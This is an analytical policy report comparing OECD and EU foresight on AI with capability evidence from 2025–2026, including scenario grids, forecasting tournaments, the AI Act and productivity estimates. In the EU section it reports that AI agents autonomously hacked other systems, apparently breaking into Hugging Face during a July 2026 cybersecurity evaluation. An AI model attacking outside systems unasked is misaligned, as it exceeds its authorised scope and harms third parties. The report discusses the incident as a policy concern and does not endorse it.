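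The Progress Stalls scenario's description of AI is out of date for software and mathematics. It has the systems of 2030 completing 4.6-hour software tasks and some university-level mathematics. AI passed the 4.6-hour mark in late 2025, and in autumn 2026 it proved or refuted conjectures that had been open for decades, with proofs that a computer could check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index.

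One of the OECD's suggested causes of a stall also looks less likely. Hobbs and colleagues thought that pretraining, the first stage in which a system learns from huge amounts of data, might stop producing gains. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine data OpenAI published on how badly 13 of its models predict text from the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The data come from one company and one kind of text, and better prediction need not make a system more useful, as the OECD had warned. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining had reached its limit in 2025.

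AI can already do much of what the Progress Slows scenario describes for mid-2030. In the scenario, AI reasons at a researcher's level in mathematics and manages software tasks of about 58 hours. AI has reached that level in mathematics, and the estimate for software tasks is 40 hours with an error factor of two, which is compatible with 58. The scenario could still be right about how much people need to review AI's work, since the results on judgement suggest that such review is often necessary.

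It is not yet clear whether Progress Continues will happen. No measurement shows AI completing the 585-hour tasks that the scenario's curve projects for mid-2030, and the scenario also requires AI to handle many stakeholders and guide robots through complex surroundings. Progress Accelerates is further from what AI can do now, because in that scenario AI can do almost any professional task on a computer, including those it fell short on in November.

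The tests provide little evidence about robots. In the OECD's inputs, AI could complete tasks of only 1.8 minutes with a simulated robot arm, and even in the Progress Continues scenario that rises to just 2 days by mid-2030. METR's tasks involve only software, so a record on them is no evidence that a robot can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. A government that has brought forward its expectations for office work by a year or more has no comparable reason to do the same for care homes or building sites.

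Continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills while in use, is also unresolved. According to Hobbs and colleagues, AI systems in October 2025 could not do this in any way that resembled human learning. This ability is one of the main differences between the scenarios: AI struggles with it in Progress Slows and does it easily in Progress Accelerates. Software tests can miss the weakness because each task is self-contained, so a system can get an excellent score without remembering anything from the day before, as an employee would need to.

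### How well experts and forecasters predicted AI

The nine experts the OECD interviewed mostly expected Progress Slows or Progress Continues. People with similar expertise had underestimated AI before. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including both specialists and superforecasters, the two groups that the OECD later planned to compare with Hypermind. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that participants assigned to results AI later achieved.

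| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A single surprise with a 10% probability would prove little. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but the four tests are related, so a general jump in AI ability would raise scores on all of them. Specialists forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters but still gave each of these results less than a 50% chance.

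The error was specific to AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, such as the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and they were almost equally accurate across all 38 settled questions. These results don't show that experts always underestimate new technology, so they don't justify speeding up every forecast.

A simple rule that extended the existing trend did at least as well as individual participants. The median of all participants' answers was much more accurate than individual answers, but not by enough to show that the group could beat the trend. This supports the OECD's decision to include trend calculations, but someone still has to choose which trend to extend. By late 2026, choosing between seven months and 135 days mattered more than choosing between the OECD's three moving scenarios.

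People who work with the data professionally can also make this error. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March she considered the forecast much too low. GPT-6 Astra's estimated time horizon is a working week, which is at about the top of that range, so her January forecast was low but still much closer than any of the OECD's curves.

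The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the tournament's results can't be used to decide whose warnings about the long run deserve more weight.

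## Scenario exercises with government officials

Governance scenarios describe who makes the rules for AI, how strict those rules are and who gets to use the technology. They mostly leave open how capable AI becomes, which is a separate question, since AI could advance quickly even under strong international rules. The OECD ran two exercises on governance before it wrote its capability scenarios, one with the Expert Group on AI Futures in November 2023 and one with government officials in October 2024.

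### The Expert Group's exercise of November 2023

The first exercise started from the six desirable and six undesirable features that staff had filtered from the survey. Members were to use backcasting, which means beginning with a future and working backwards to the decisions that could produce it.

Members wanted the scenarios to take account of differences between countries, such as how industrialised they are and how they usually regulate. They also asked for scenarios showing what happens when international arrangements exclude some countries or a policy excludes a minority. According to the OECD, one expert took nearly the opposite position, arguing that a democracy should introduce AI once a majority is satisfied, collect the large gains quickly and accommodate everyone else afterwards, because seeking a compromise between opposed extremes is slow. This might well bring the gains sooner,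 but the minority would have to trust the majority to accommodate them later.

The members' policy ideas differed just as much. One thought data protection law might be the most effective way to manage some of AI's harms. Another wanted governments to build up their capacity to regulate AI specifically, and named four conditions:

- money for technical skills and for regulators with real authority
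- legal power to impose penalties
- enough international cooperation to prevent "substitution effects", presumably companies moving to countries with looser rules
- political support in communities around the world

They also disagreed about whether nuclear treaties are a useful model. One expert said the comparison breaks down quickly because the harm from AI is invisible, and others replied that radiation is invisible too. The group later began a paper on such analogies, which also covered the governance of biological weapons.

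The exercise was the group's third meeting, held on 9 November 2023. For this meeting, unlike the others, the OECD lists an attributed summary and a video recording, so outsiders can check who argued for which policy.

The exercise's contribution to the group's policy work is less clear. The list of policy options did not grow between the survey and June 2024, though new ideas may have replaced old ones that staff merged or dropped. The OECD credits the options to research, discussion and the survey together, so a reader can't tell which of the ten final priorities, if any, came from the scenarios.

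### The Global Strategy Group, October 2024

The Global Strategy Group is an informal forum in which governments discuss world trends and the OECD's own direction. Its meeting of 15 and 16 October 2024, co-chaired by Canada and Greece, was about the future of global AI governance, with a focus on emerging and developing economies. The Expert Group's scenarios were a key input.

The OECD based the meeting's four scenarios on a grid with two axes, one for safety and responsibility and the other for inclusion and access. It chose these axes to reflect the main strands of the global debate on AI policy, and says the grid guided the scenarios without limiting them.

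| | Inclusion and access: high priority | Inclusion and access: low priority |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety and responsibility: high priority** | Ideal: trustworthy AI that benefits everyone | Suboptimal: safety at the expense of access |
| **Safety and responsibility: low priority** | Suboptimal: access at the expense of safety | Worst case: neither goal achieved |

The six desirable features from 2023 fit these axes, since three concern safety and three concern who benefits from AI and who controls it. The OECD does not mention deriving the axes from that list, but the similarity suggests that the officials were discussing a condensed version of it. The grid added two mixed worlds, in which governments achieve one goal and neglect the other, whereas the experts' 2023 lists only set good features against bad ones.

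The OECD's public description of the four worlds is only a few lines long, but we can imagine what the mixed ones might contain. In the world that puts safety first, a few licensed companies might sell carefully tested systems to rich countries, while a health ministry in a poor country waits years for approval or can't afford to buy them. If access came first instead, both that ministry and a criminal group could download a powerful model for free.

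Participants discussed two themes in each of the four scenarios. One was what AI innovation would do for sustainable development, the environment, productivity, work and social cohesion. The other was how to keep markets competitive and manage shifts in power between countries. The whole meeting, including these eight discussions, lasted a day and a half.

The meeting had two parts. The first, on global AI governance, included countries applying to join the OECD, members of the Global Partnership on AI, other non-members, and the bodies that represent business and trade unions at the OECD. Only OECD members attended the second, on what the scenarios meant for the OECD itself. It is reasonable for members to decide their organisation's programme, but it meant that most emerging economies helped to discuss the problem but not the OECD's response.

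Civil society is missing from both the OECD's list of participants and the list of groups consulted on the scenarios. The second list covers scientists, industry, emerging and developing economies and other international organisations. At a 2021 OECD event on AI and work, civil society had its own representative alongside business, labour and the technical community. Its absence here is awkward because inclusion was one of the exercise's two axes, although the OECD may have heard from such groups in other ways.

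The OECD says the discussions produced "actionable insights on AI for policymakers", supported the dialogue on global governance and helped to shape the OECD's strategic direction. It gives no example of these insights or of a decision that changed. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, but the OECD could have published the conclusions without breaking it.

### What a two-by-two grid can show

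Foresight teams usually build a grid by listing the forces that could shape the future and choosing two very important and uncertain ones as its axes. They then describe the two ends of each axis and write a story for each of the four combinations.

The method's main advantage is that it forces the scenarios to differ. People asked for four futures without a grid may produce four versions of what they already expect. On a grid, each scenario must differ from every other on at least one axis, and from one of them on both. A grid also has only four combinations, and the exercise uses all of them. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which the British government's science office prepared quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, used five uncertainties. Even with only two possible outcomes for each, they would give 32 combinations, and the six in the later British set would give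 64. People working with that many combinations have to use their judgement to pick a few.

Unlike the usual scenario axes, the OECD's two axes, safety and access, are both things nearly everyone wants. Anyone who values them will prefer a world with both to a world with one, and a world with one to a world with neither. This ranking follows from the choice of axes, so it was predictable before the officials met.

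The officials did need to know whether the best corner is reachable, but the grid can't show that. In the OECD's two suboptimal worlds, governments pursue one goal "at the expense of the other", which implies that the goals compete, whereas in the ideal world they don't. The grid contains both possibilities because the OECD drew four boxes, and the method doesn't test which of them corresponds to policies that governments could adopt.

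Suppose a government must decide how a company may release a powerful new model, and experts rate each option from 0 to 10 on safety and on access. An option achieves either goal if its rating for that goal is 7 or more. All the ratings are invented.

| Invented option | Safety | Access | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved customers may use it | 8 | 3 | Safety at the expense of access |
| Anyone may download it at once | 3 | 8 | Access at the expense of safety |
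| Anyone may download it after a year of tests | 6 | 6 | Worst case |
| Approved customers only, with subsidies for poor countries | 8 | 7 | Ideal |

If subsidies work as well as assumed in the last row, the two goals hardly conflict. If nobody will pay for them, the government has only the first three options and must give something up. Whether the goals conflict therefore depends on money and engineering, and officials would have to compare policies rather than worlds to find out.

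Another weakness is that a grid with only "high" and "low" has no category for the partial successes that most negotiations produce. In the third row, a compromise that does fairly well on both goals ends up in the worst-case world, next to an option that scores 1 and 1. If the line were at 5 instead of 7, the same compromise would be in the ideal world.

The OECD's own advisers disagreed about whether AI safety competes with other goals for attention or helps to achieve them. In September 2023, one expert argued that debates about AI's broad effects on society should come before narrower work on safety, partly because developing countries have very different needs. Another replied that encouraging safety was a necessary step because it would make governments better able to regulate.

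A month after the officials met, the Expert Group returned to the subject when it discussed open models. The OECD had noted earlier that free access to models could stop a few companies from taking the whole market, but that safeguards against misuse might be weak or absent. According to the OECD, the experts thought the balance between these benefits and risks varied from case to case, and they considered systematic ways of evaluating it an important area for research. Weighing that balance would have been a good subject for the Global Strategy Group, but it would have required a different exercise.

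### Axes without a best corner

*Advanced AI Futures* (Wolf, 2025) describes an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, that uses two axes. The first is whether AI advances rapidly towards autonomous, general-purpose systems or levels off at narrower uses. The second is whether a few actors or many control its development. The centre wrote five scenarios from these axes, one more than the four combinations they give.

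Rapid progress under a few companies could be easier to supervise, because a regulator would have only a few laboratories to inspect, but it could also give those companies more power than the regulator. With many developers, no single company dominates, but a dangerous model is more likely to escape control somewhere. Officials could reasonably disagree about which is worse, and to argue their case they would have to say how much concentration of power they would accept for a given gain in safety. The axes aren't perfectly neutral, since the OECD's experts had listed harmful concentration of power among their undesirable features, but no scenario is obviously the best before the discussion begins.

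The UK government uses a similar test for its scenarios, choosing factors that seem most influential and remain highly uncertain. "Safety and responsibility" would fit this test badly because governments largely choose it themselves. Scenarios built on uncertainties outside the government's control let a minister ask how a policy would perform if the world turned out differently, whereas the OECD's ideal world assumes that good policy has already succeeded.

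The OECD grid leaves out uncertainty about AI capability. The same "ideal" governance might be strict enough for the assistants in Progress Stalls but far too weak for the systems in Progress Accelerates. Combining the four governance worlds with the four capability scenarios would give 16 cases. The officials could not have done this in October 2024 because the capability scenarios did not appear until 16 months later. In November 2024, a member of the Expert Group said that analysts need to understand the technology before they can predict its effects, and by March 2025 the group's agenda consisted mainly of detailed work on AI capabilities and AI agents (OECD, 2025).

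### The case for starting from shared goals

The OECD had good reasons to choose goals as axes. The Global Strategy Group was meant to help set a direction, and officials can't do that by discussing only things outside their control. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* puts guiding values first among its five elements, and its examples include both safety and inclusion. An exercise that followed the framework would naturally begin with the question of what governments want from AI.

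Such axes also make diplomatic sense. A grid based on rivalry between the United States and China, or on the power of a few American companies, would have put some delegations on the defensive from the start. Because wealthy countries often stress safety and developing countries often stress access, giving each concern its own axis shows both groups that their priority counts. The two suboptimal worlds also let each group explain what it would lose if the other's priority prevailed.

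But the governments had already agreed on the goals. The OECD's AI Principles have included both inclusive growth and safety since 2019, so a meeting that confirms them adds little. The disagreements are about trade-offs and funding, such as how much delay a developing country should accept for more testing, or who should pay for its access. The OECD could have kept its axes and asked each delegation which of the two suboptimal worlds it would choose if the ideal one were out of reach. Publishing how the delegations split, even without naming countries, would have shown other governments where a bargain was possible.

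### Evidence that workshops change decisions

The OECD's 2024 chapter on the future of AI describes foresight as a way to reveal hidden assumptions, challenge dominant views and consider outcomes that people might otherwise ignore. Most of the available evidence is about whether people like the method, rather than whether it changes their thinking in these ways.

In June 2024 some members of the Expert Group asked for more scenario exercises of the kind they had already done. One suggested "mediocre futures", in which a few AI abilities improve dramatically and most other things stay the same, because it would then be easier to trace an effect to its cause. The British government says that departments have used its 2023 scenarios widely and that the scenarios are "in regular demand". Officials evidently find scenarios useful enough to keep requesting them, but this demand isn't evidence that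 scenarios changed any official's decision.

A Canadian exercise shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a workshop. In spring 2025, the think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop. Participants received a background paper with the scenarios in advance. The overarching finding of the resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, is that governments must prepare for the full range of possible AI developments, including AGI. That may be good advice, but spending a day on a range of scenarios would naturally lead people to it. The report draws its main messages from both the discussion and the background literature, so participants might have reached the same view from the background paper alone.

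A proper test would need a comparison group. The organisers could ask all the officials to rate a set of policies, assign half of them at random to the workshop, give the other half only the background paper, and then have everyone rate the policies again. The groups would be small, with only 19 people in each if every one of the OECD's 38 member countries sent one official. If their final ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the workshop would have to change the average by about 1.8 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. On the OECD's importance scale, that is almost the distance between "important" and "among the most important". Comparing how much each official's rating changed would reveal smaller effects, provided that officials who did not attend the workshop gave much the same answers both times.

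## Foresight on AI in the European Commission and Parliament

The EU institutions both do foresight and write binding law, so a study of future AI could in principle influence a decision much faster there than at the OECD, whose advice governments are free to ignore. The EU studies published since 2024 treat AI mostly as a question of competitiveness and dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. They mention loss of control but propose little to prevent it. There is hardly any evidence that foresight shaped the AI Act.

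### The foresight units

The Commission's main foresight product is its annual Strategic Foresight Report. The series began in 2020 and skipped only 2024, the year of the European elections (Damen, 2025, *Strategic Foresight Report 2025*). Each report is an official communication to the Parliament and to the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, so the Commission endorses the text. With the first report, the Commission set out to bring foresight into every area of policy. EU Reporter gives a plan for critical raw materials as the first example of this.

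The Joint Research Centre (JRC) can write more freely than the Commission does in its official statements, but with less authority. Its *Generative AI Outlook Report* (2025) opens with a notice that the contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The JRC has also written general scenarios of the EU's place in the world in 2040, which other departments can use to test their plans.

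The Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) is made up of elected politicians, who choose subjects and commission studies, often from outside academics. The Parliament's research service also has a Policy Foresight Unit, which examines how well existing EU policies might work in the future. *Future-proofing the Quantum Europe Strategy for 2040* (Pataki and d'Ambrosio, November 2025) did this for the EU's plan to lead in quantum technology by 2030. It started from a policy, whereas the OECD's capability scenarios start from possible worlds and leave readers to work out the policies.

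The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS) connects nine EU institutions and bodies, including the Commission, the Parliament, the Council and the Court of Auditors. It publishes a long-term trends report every few years and shorter papers on single subjects. It also runs a joint horizon scan. *EVP Šefčovič speech on the ESPAS Global Trends Report*, given in 2024 by the commissioner then in charge of foresight, describes the scan as a tool for preparedness.

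These bodies share so many people and sources that agreement between their reports is weak evidence that the reports are right. When writing its 2025 report, the Commission consulted ESPAS and took examples from the ESPAS scan. Commission experts then helped prepare ESPAS's paper on AI.

### Five studies of AI, 2024 to 2026

*Global Trends to 2040* (Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, 2024) is the fourth ESPAS trends report, drafted with help from colleagues across the nine ESPAS bodies. It analyses trends in ten policy areas. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) highlights two themes: growing division, including in how technology spreads, and the links between policy areas. ESPAS later summarised the report's finding on AI as a possibility that AI could be the biggest technological disruptor for Europe since the Second World War. That description would fit either a productivity boom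 or a disaster, so it gives governments a reason to pay attention but no indication of what to prepare for.

The JRC's June 2025 outlook examines the nearer-term effects of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) on healthcare, education, science, cybersecurity, creative industries and public services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission's Joint Research Centre adopted the generative Artificial Intelligence outlook report*. The outlook's recommendations include teaching critical thinking and media literacy to limit the damage from disinformation.

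The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025) describes a resilient EU in 2040 and recommends eight areas of action. It covers AI alongside many other subjects, including defence, climate change and an ageing population. The Commission issued a public call for evidence and consulted its own departments, national governments, EU agencies, think tanks and ESPAS. It also drew on its recent strategies and on three reports by former heads of state or government: Mario Draghi on competitiveness, Enrico Letta on the single market and Sauli Niinistö on preparedness for crises.

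ESPAS's *Artificial intelligence, quantum and cybersecurity by 2040* covers advanced AI most extensively. Experts from four Commission departments, the Parliament, the Court of Auditors and outside organisations reviewed the literature, held a workshop, interviewed senior experts and put questions to AI models that the JRC manages. The paper doesn't identify which passages, if any, draw on the models' answers. It cites an EU strategy from October 2025, so ESPAS completed it in that month or later.

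The paper looks 15 years ahead but concedes that many of its projections apply only to the next couple of years. If current trends continue, it expects AI to enter every part of the economy, society and government within those 15 years and to need less and less human direction. This is roughly the OECD's Progress Continues scenario extended to 2040. ESPAS recognises that the trend could break, because companies might build more data centres than they need or the equipment might age faster than expected, and it notes that the European Central Bank has warned of a possible market correction. But it doesn't work out what Europe should do if that happens.

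ESPAS has used scenarios for other subjects. Its paper on semiconductors describes four futures for European chipmaking by 2030 (continuity, rise, decline and collapse), and its paper on populism also has four. A set of scenarios for AI came only in May 2026, in *The futures of artificial intelligence*, a 42-page report from the EU's Publications Office. It presents three scenarios for how AI might develop and applies them to European research and innovation. It recommends acting under uncertainty, spreading AI more widely through the economy and developing a distinctly European approach. Scenarios are well suited to producing advice like the first recommendation, but the other two were already EU policy.

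The same problem affects the Commission's 2025 report. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil society groups, welcomed the report but found its analysis too close to "current political trajectories". In its *Strategic Foresight Report 2025*, the EESC asks for several sharply different scenarios and a transparent method. The criticism is fair, because a report that starts from the Commission's strategies and the Draghi report is likely to end by recommending them. The Commission's report presents its planned "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, as a promising example of strategy.

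ESPAS does something similar in its chapter on AI, whose first sentence closely resembles that of the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025). Both describe AI as advancing "at an unprecedented pace" and say it will transform industry and the public sector. ESPAS cites the strategy, so the resemblance isn't improper, but foresight is supposed to test strategies rather than repeat them.

The Commission called its 2025 report transitional and promised that, from 2026, the reports would use a full foresight process with alternative scenarios. It chose the future of the EU in a changing world as the subject for 2026. That subject is broad enough that the report could cover AI in depth or again give it only a few paragraphs.

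### A horizon scan from signal to finding

Horizon scanners usually begin by collecting small items, such as a research result, a patent or an unusual product. They group related items, discuss what each group might lead to and choose a few to publish. Four boxes in the Commission's 2025 report come from the ESPAS scan. Three cover control of raw materials and clean technology, research on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, and life in the deep sea and underground. The fourth, "A penny for your thoughts", covers neural data and AI.

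The signal was that wearable devices can record neural data, meaning signals from a person's nervous system, and that technology firms increasingly want such data. The box combines this with claims that large language models can already take people's emotions into account and that algorithms can predict which posts will spread unusually widely on social media. According to the Commission, these developments together could make it possible to steer the political behaviour of individuals and whole societies. The box gives extending privacy rights to neural data as a possible response.

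The three starting claims are about things that already existed in 2025, but the conclusion is a guess about how they would work together. The box offers no evidence that they belong together, or that neural data would add much to what a political campaign can already learn from the posts a voter reads and shares. For example, a headband may show that a voter is anxious, but the campaign might have guessed that from her searches.

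The scale of the effect is also a judgement. If 5% of voters wore such a device, a campaign got the data of one in five of them, and better targeting changed the votes of 2% of that group, the campaign would change 8,000 votes in an election with 40 million, or 0.02%. All three assumptions are invented. If ordinary earphones had neural sensors and 60% of voters wore them, the other assumptions would give 96,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. The importance of the signal therefore depends heavily on how many people will wear the devices, which the box doesn't cover.

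The editors also chose to put the box in the chapter on threats to democracy. In a chapter on health, the same devices might have appeared mainly as an opportunity, since ESPAS expects medical brain-computer interfaces to help people who can't otherwise move or speak.

ESPAS's paper on AI warns that consumer brain-computer interfaces will probably turn the brain into a "new battlefield" for cyberattacks, and asks the EU to identify the risks early and speed up new rules. The threat to neural data is one of the few speculative AI risks for which EU foresight papers have suggested a specific legal response.

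The EESC wants a permanent channel for sending weak signals to the Commission, because it believes its members are well placed to notice them. More signals would reduce the chance of missing something but also give the editors more to reject. A list of rejected signals would help more with judging the scan, because outsiders could check after five years whether the editors had rejected something important, which they can't do from four published boxes.

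### Competitiveness, dependence and rights

Most of the AI recommendations from the Commission and ESPAS concern Europe's position in the market and its reliance on foreign companies. The table compares the two reports' proposals.

| Concern | European Commission, 2025 report | ESPAS, AI paper |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | AI gigafactories, simpler rules for strategic projects | More risk capital, European champions in AI |
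| Foreign dependence | European data centres and advanced AI models | European cloud, chips and data centres, support through public procurement |
| Fundamental rights | Debate on privacy rights for neural data, AI in line with European values | Laws protecting people's image and voice, action on brain-computer interfaces |
| Loss of control | Assess misalignment in the most advanced models, precaution on superintelligence | International cooperation to explore the risks and advantages of superintelligence |

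Solid figures support the concern about dependence. The Commission reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about 70% of the EU's cloud infrastructure. According to ESPAS, the United States had 85% of commercially available AI capacity in 2025, and the EU had 12 of the world's 122 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. A hospital that runs on a foreign cloud service can lose access because of a trade dispute or a technical failure. Both reports treat this as a security problem as well as an economic one.

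Whether China or the United States leads in AI depends on what is counted. The European Commission's *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?* reports that, in the JRC's outlook, China has 60% of the world's activity in generative AI, the United States 12% and the EU 7%. ESPAS's figures for AI capacity put the United States far ahead and give China about 10%. Europe is behind on both measures, which probably explains why the reports reach such similar conclusions.

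ESPAS wants the EU to keep trying to catch up in general-purpose AI, perhaps with smaller models that anyone can adapt, trained on less but better data. It also suggests a joint European laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. ESPAS acknowledges that the plan for general-purpose AI needs more discussion and realistic expectations.

The proposal is in some tension with the paper's own warnings. ESPAS notes that strong competition may lead companies to neglect risk management, and that criminals can misuse openly released models. Another serious competitor would increase the competition, and a policy built on open models would give criminals more models to misuse. The Commission comes close to making a good counterargument, that the EU can influence how advanced AI is built only if some of it is built in Europe. Which argument is stronger depends on whether a European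 laboratory that was behind and short of money would be more careful than an American one, a question neither report examines.

These documents give less space to fundamental rights than to competitiveness, but they offer more concrete proposals on rights than on loss of control over AI. ESPAS asks the EU to consider urgent legislation to protect people's image and voice from deepfakes, citing Denmark and Italy as examples. It warns that officials may trust AI too much and copy its errors into public decisions. The JRC's outlook also stresses fundamental rights, and the European Commission's *Generative AI set to transform EU economy but requires further policy action* repeats that message and reports almost €700 million to bring generative AI into industries such as manufacturing and health.

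These reports often link concerns about rights with concerns about dependence on foreign AI. ESPAS worries that models from abroad will follow other countries' values. It gives the example of speech, where the US government and industry leaders favour almost unlimited freedom, while the EU has strong policies on hate speech and disinformation. A European model would address this concern, which gives the EU another reason for industrial policy.

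### Loss of control and AGI

The ESPAS paper's summary lists an existential risk to humanity among the risks of AI: people could lose control of the technology once it exceeds the abilities of the brightest humans. The paper later cites warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, and mentions the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training more powerful models.

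The recommendations are much weaker. ESPAS states that superintelligence is not inevitable and depends on the choices of the main players, and that countries need to cooperate to better explore its risks and advantages. It lists alignment among research problems and warns that rules made after the fact may come too late to prevent irreversible harm. It doesn't say which development should trigger action, who would act or what they would do. The same paper does ask for deadlines, training, investment and plans that cover government contractors to deal with quantum computers that could break today's encryption, a danger ESPAS also places some years ahead.

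The Commission's 2025 report is vaguer about the danger but slightly more specific about the remedy. The Commission wants the EU to assess and reduce the risks of "misuse, malfunction or misalignment" in the most advanced models. The report mentions superintelligence once, in a list of controversial technologies that also includes human augmentation, advanced ocean exploration and solar geoengineering. The Commission recommends a responsible, precautionary approach to all of them, along with international rules.

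The report also says that AI can give ordinary people capabilities that only governments or experts used to have, including advanced bioweapons. It cites an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which is mainly about AI's potential benefits. The claim may well be right, but the report should support it with research on biological misuse.

Neither report estimates when AGI might arrive. ESPAS defines AGI as AI able to perform any complex intellectual task a human can, and reports that some experts expect it in two to three years and others in a decade or more. RAND (2025) and the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the five scenarios mentioned earlier, did give an estimate in a joint report on Europe. They used a less demanding definition of AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and found it plausible that it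 would arrive between 2030 and 2040 and possible that it would arrive sooner.

If they are right, AGI will arrive within the period that the ESPAS paper covers, and the paper's expectation that people will oversee the work of AI agents may not hold until 2040. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* recommends that the Commission's president order a report on preparing for AGI, with the same political weight as Draghi's. The comparison is apt because the ESPAS paper refers to Draghi's report repeatedly, and it would probably have covered AGI in more depth if there had been an equally prominent report on the subject.

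ESPAS had already used the Centre's scenario study as a source for statements about concentrated power and weaknesses in AI systems, but the ESPAS paper does not include the scenarios themselves.

The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) opens with a list of recent shocks, including Russian attacks, energy prices, wildfires and rogue AI agents that hacked other systems autonomously. The last item probably refers to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that METR later investigated.

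ESPAS divided the cyber risks of more capable AI into attacks on AI systems and attacks by criminals or foreign states using AI. Agents that attack an outside company without anyone asking them to don't fit well in either group. ESPAS discussed loss of control separately, as a problem of AGI and superintelligence, but the agents of July 2026 were neither. A reader of the paper would have correctly expected more AI-assisted hacking, but would not have expected agents to launch attacks unasked until a later decade.

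The incident seems to have changed the Commission's language more than its plans for industry. In the competitiveness chapter of its work programme, the Commission promises a blueprint for industrial AI in five areas, including health, transport and defence, and measures to strengthen Europe in chips, data and computing power. It also promises to strengthen cyber preparedness, but does not mention autonomous agents there.

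### General-purpose models before ChatGPT

The ESPAS trends report *Challenges and Choices for Europe Global Trends to 2030* was published in April 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It named AI and quantum computing as technologies in which Europeans lagged behind China and the United States. That was accurate, and it is still the main message of EU foresight on AI. But it is a forecast about Europe's competitive position, and it would have been just as true if AI had remained a collection of separate tools for translation, medical scans and advertising.

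In April 2019, language models that could write passable paragraphs were only a few months old, and most specialists did not expect them to become general-purpose products so soon. The Parliament's special committee on AI had less excuse, because its final report, which the Parliament adopted in May 2022, came two years after GPT-3 had shown that one model could translate, summarise and write code. The committee's best-known conclusion was again that the EU had fallen behind and should set global standards.

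The people negotiating the AI Act noticed general-purpose systems before ChatGPT. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI mainly by intended use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and had no obligations for general-purpose models. In November 2021, the Council's draft added an article on general-purpose systems, and by May 2022 national governments were discussing duties for the companies that make them. Lawyers didn't need a forecast to see that a system without a single purpose has no obvious place in a law organised by purpose; they only had to read the proposal closely with GPT-3 in mind.

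### Foresight and the AI Act

The final Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". There is no published link between these rules and any of the Commission's or ESPAS's foresight exercises. Foresight staff may have advised colleagues informally, but the reports contain no claim of influence on the Act.

The influence of EU rules on foresight is easier to find. The JRC's outlook, published a year after the AI Act, examined generative AI against the Act's requirements and called for policy to stay closely aligned with the Act and with EU data law. The Commission's 2025 report praises the code of practice for general-purpose AI as a de facto standard for the safety of advanced models. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and civil society, and published it in July 2025. Developers of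 the most advanced models who sign the code must assess four risks, one of which is loss of control. The EU has therefore dealt with loss of control in more detail in its guidance for companies than in its foresight studies.

Foresight has had no more visible effect on the Act's revision. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, mainly because technical standards were late and companies had complained about costs. The Commission's foresight report, published two months earlier, recommended simpler regulation in general and "stress-testing" EU policies for resilience, but it didn't test the Act's timetable against faster or slower progress in AI.

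Testing the AI Act against different scenarios can be simple. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. In the OECD's scenario paper, algorithms improve fast enough to halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every eight months. At that rate, a developer in 2030 could match a 2025 model trained with 10^25 calculations by using about 5.5 × 10^22, far below the limit. If algorithms stopped improving, the limit would still catch the same level of ability in 2030.

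The Commission can change the Act's threshold and can also designate a model that falls below it, but officials have to know when to use those powers. A foresight unit could tell them which measurements to watch, such as the least computing power used to train any model that passes a given safety-relevant test, and how large a fall should lead to a review.

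## Economic projections of AI's effects

The OECD's Economics Department most recently estimated that AI would add about 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the large rich economies for ten years. All of these estimates are based on AI that helps people do their present tasks faster. The EU's foresight studies and the OECD's capability scenarios do not estimate AI's effect on economic growth. The International Labour Organization, UN Trade and Development and the International Monetary Fund have published figures that measure other things.

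### The OECD's formula

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth*, made the first estimates, mainly for the United States. Their method starts with sectors such as finance or construction. For each one, they multiply three numbers:

*productivity gain over ten years = gain on an affected task × share of tasks exposed to AI × share of firms using AI*

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output a sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital together.

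In all the main scenarios, AI raises people's performance on an affected task by 30%, which is the average of the three most precise experimental results. Experiments have found gains ranging from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. The economists left out the largest gains, mostly among programmers, in case the experiments had concentrated on work that suits AI unusually well.

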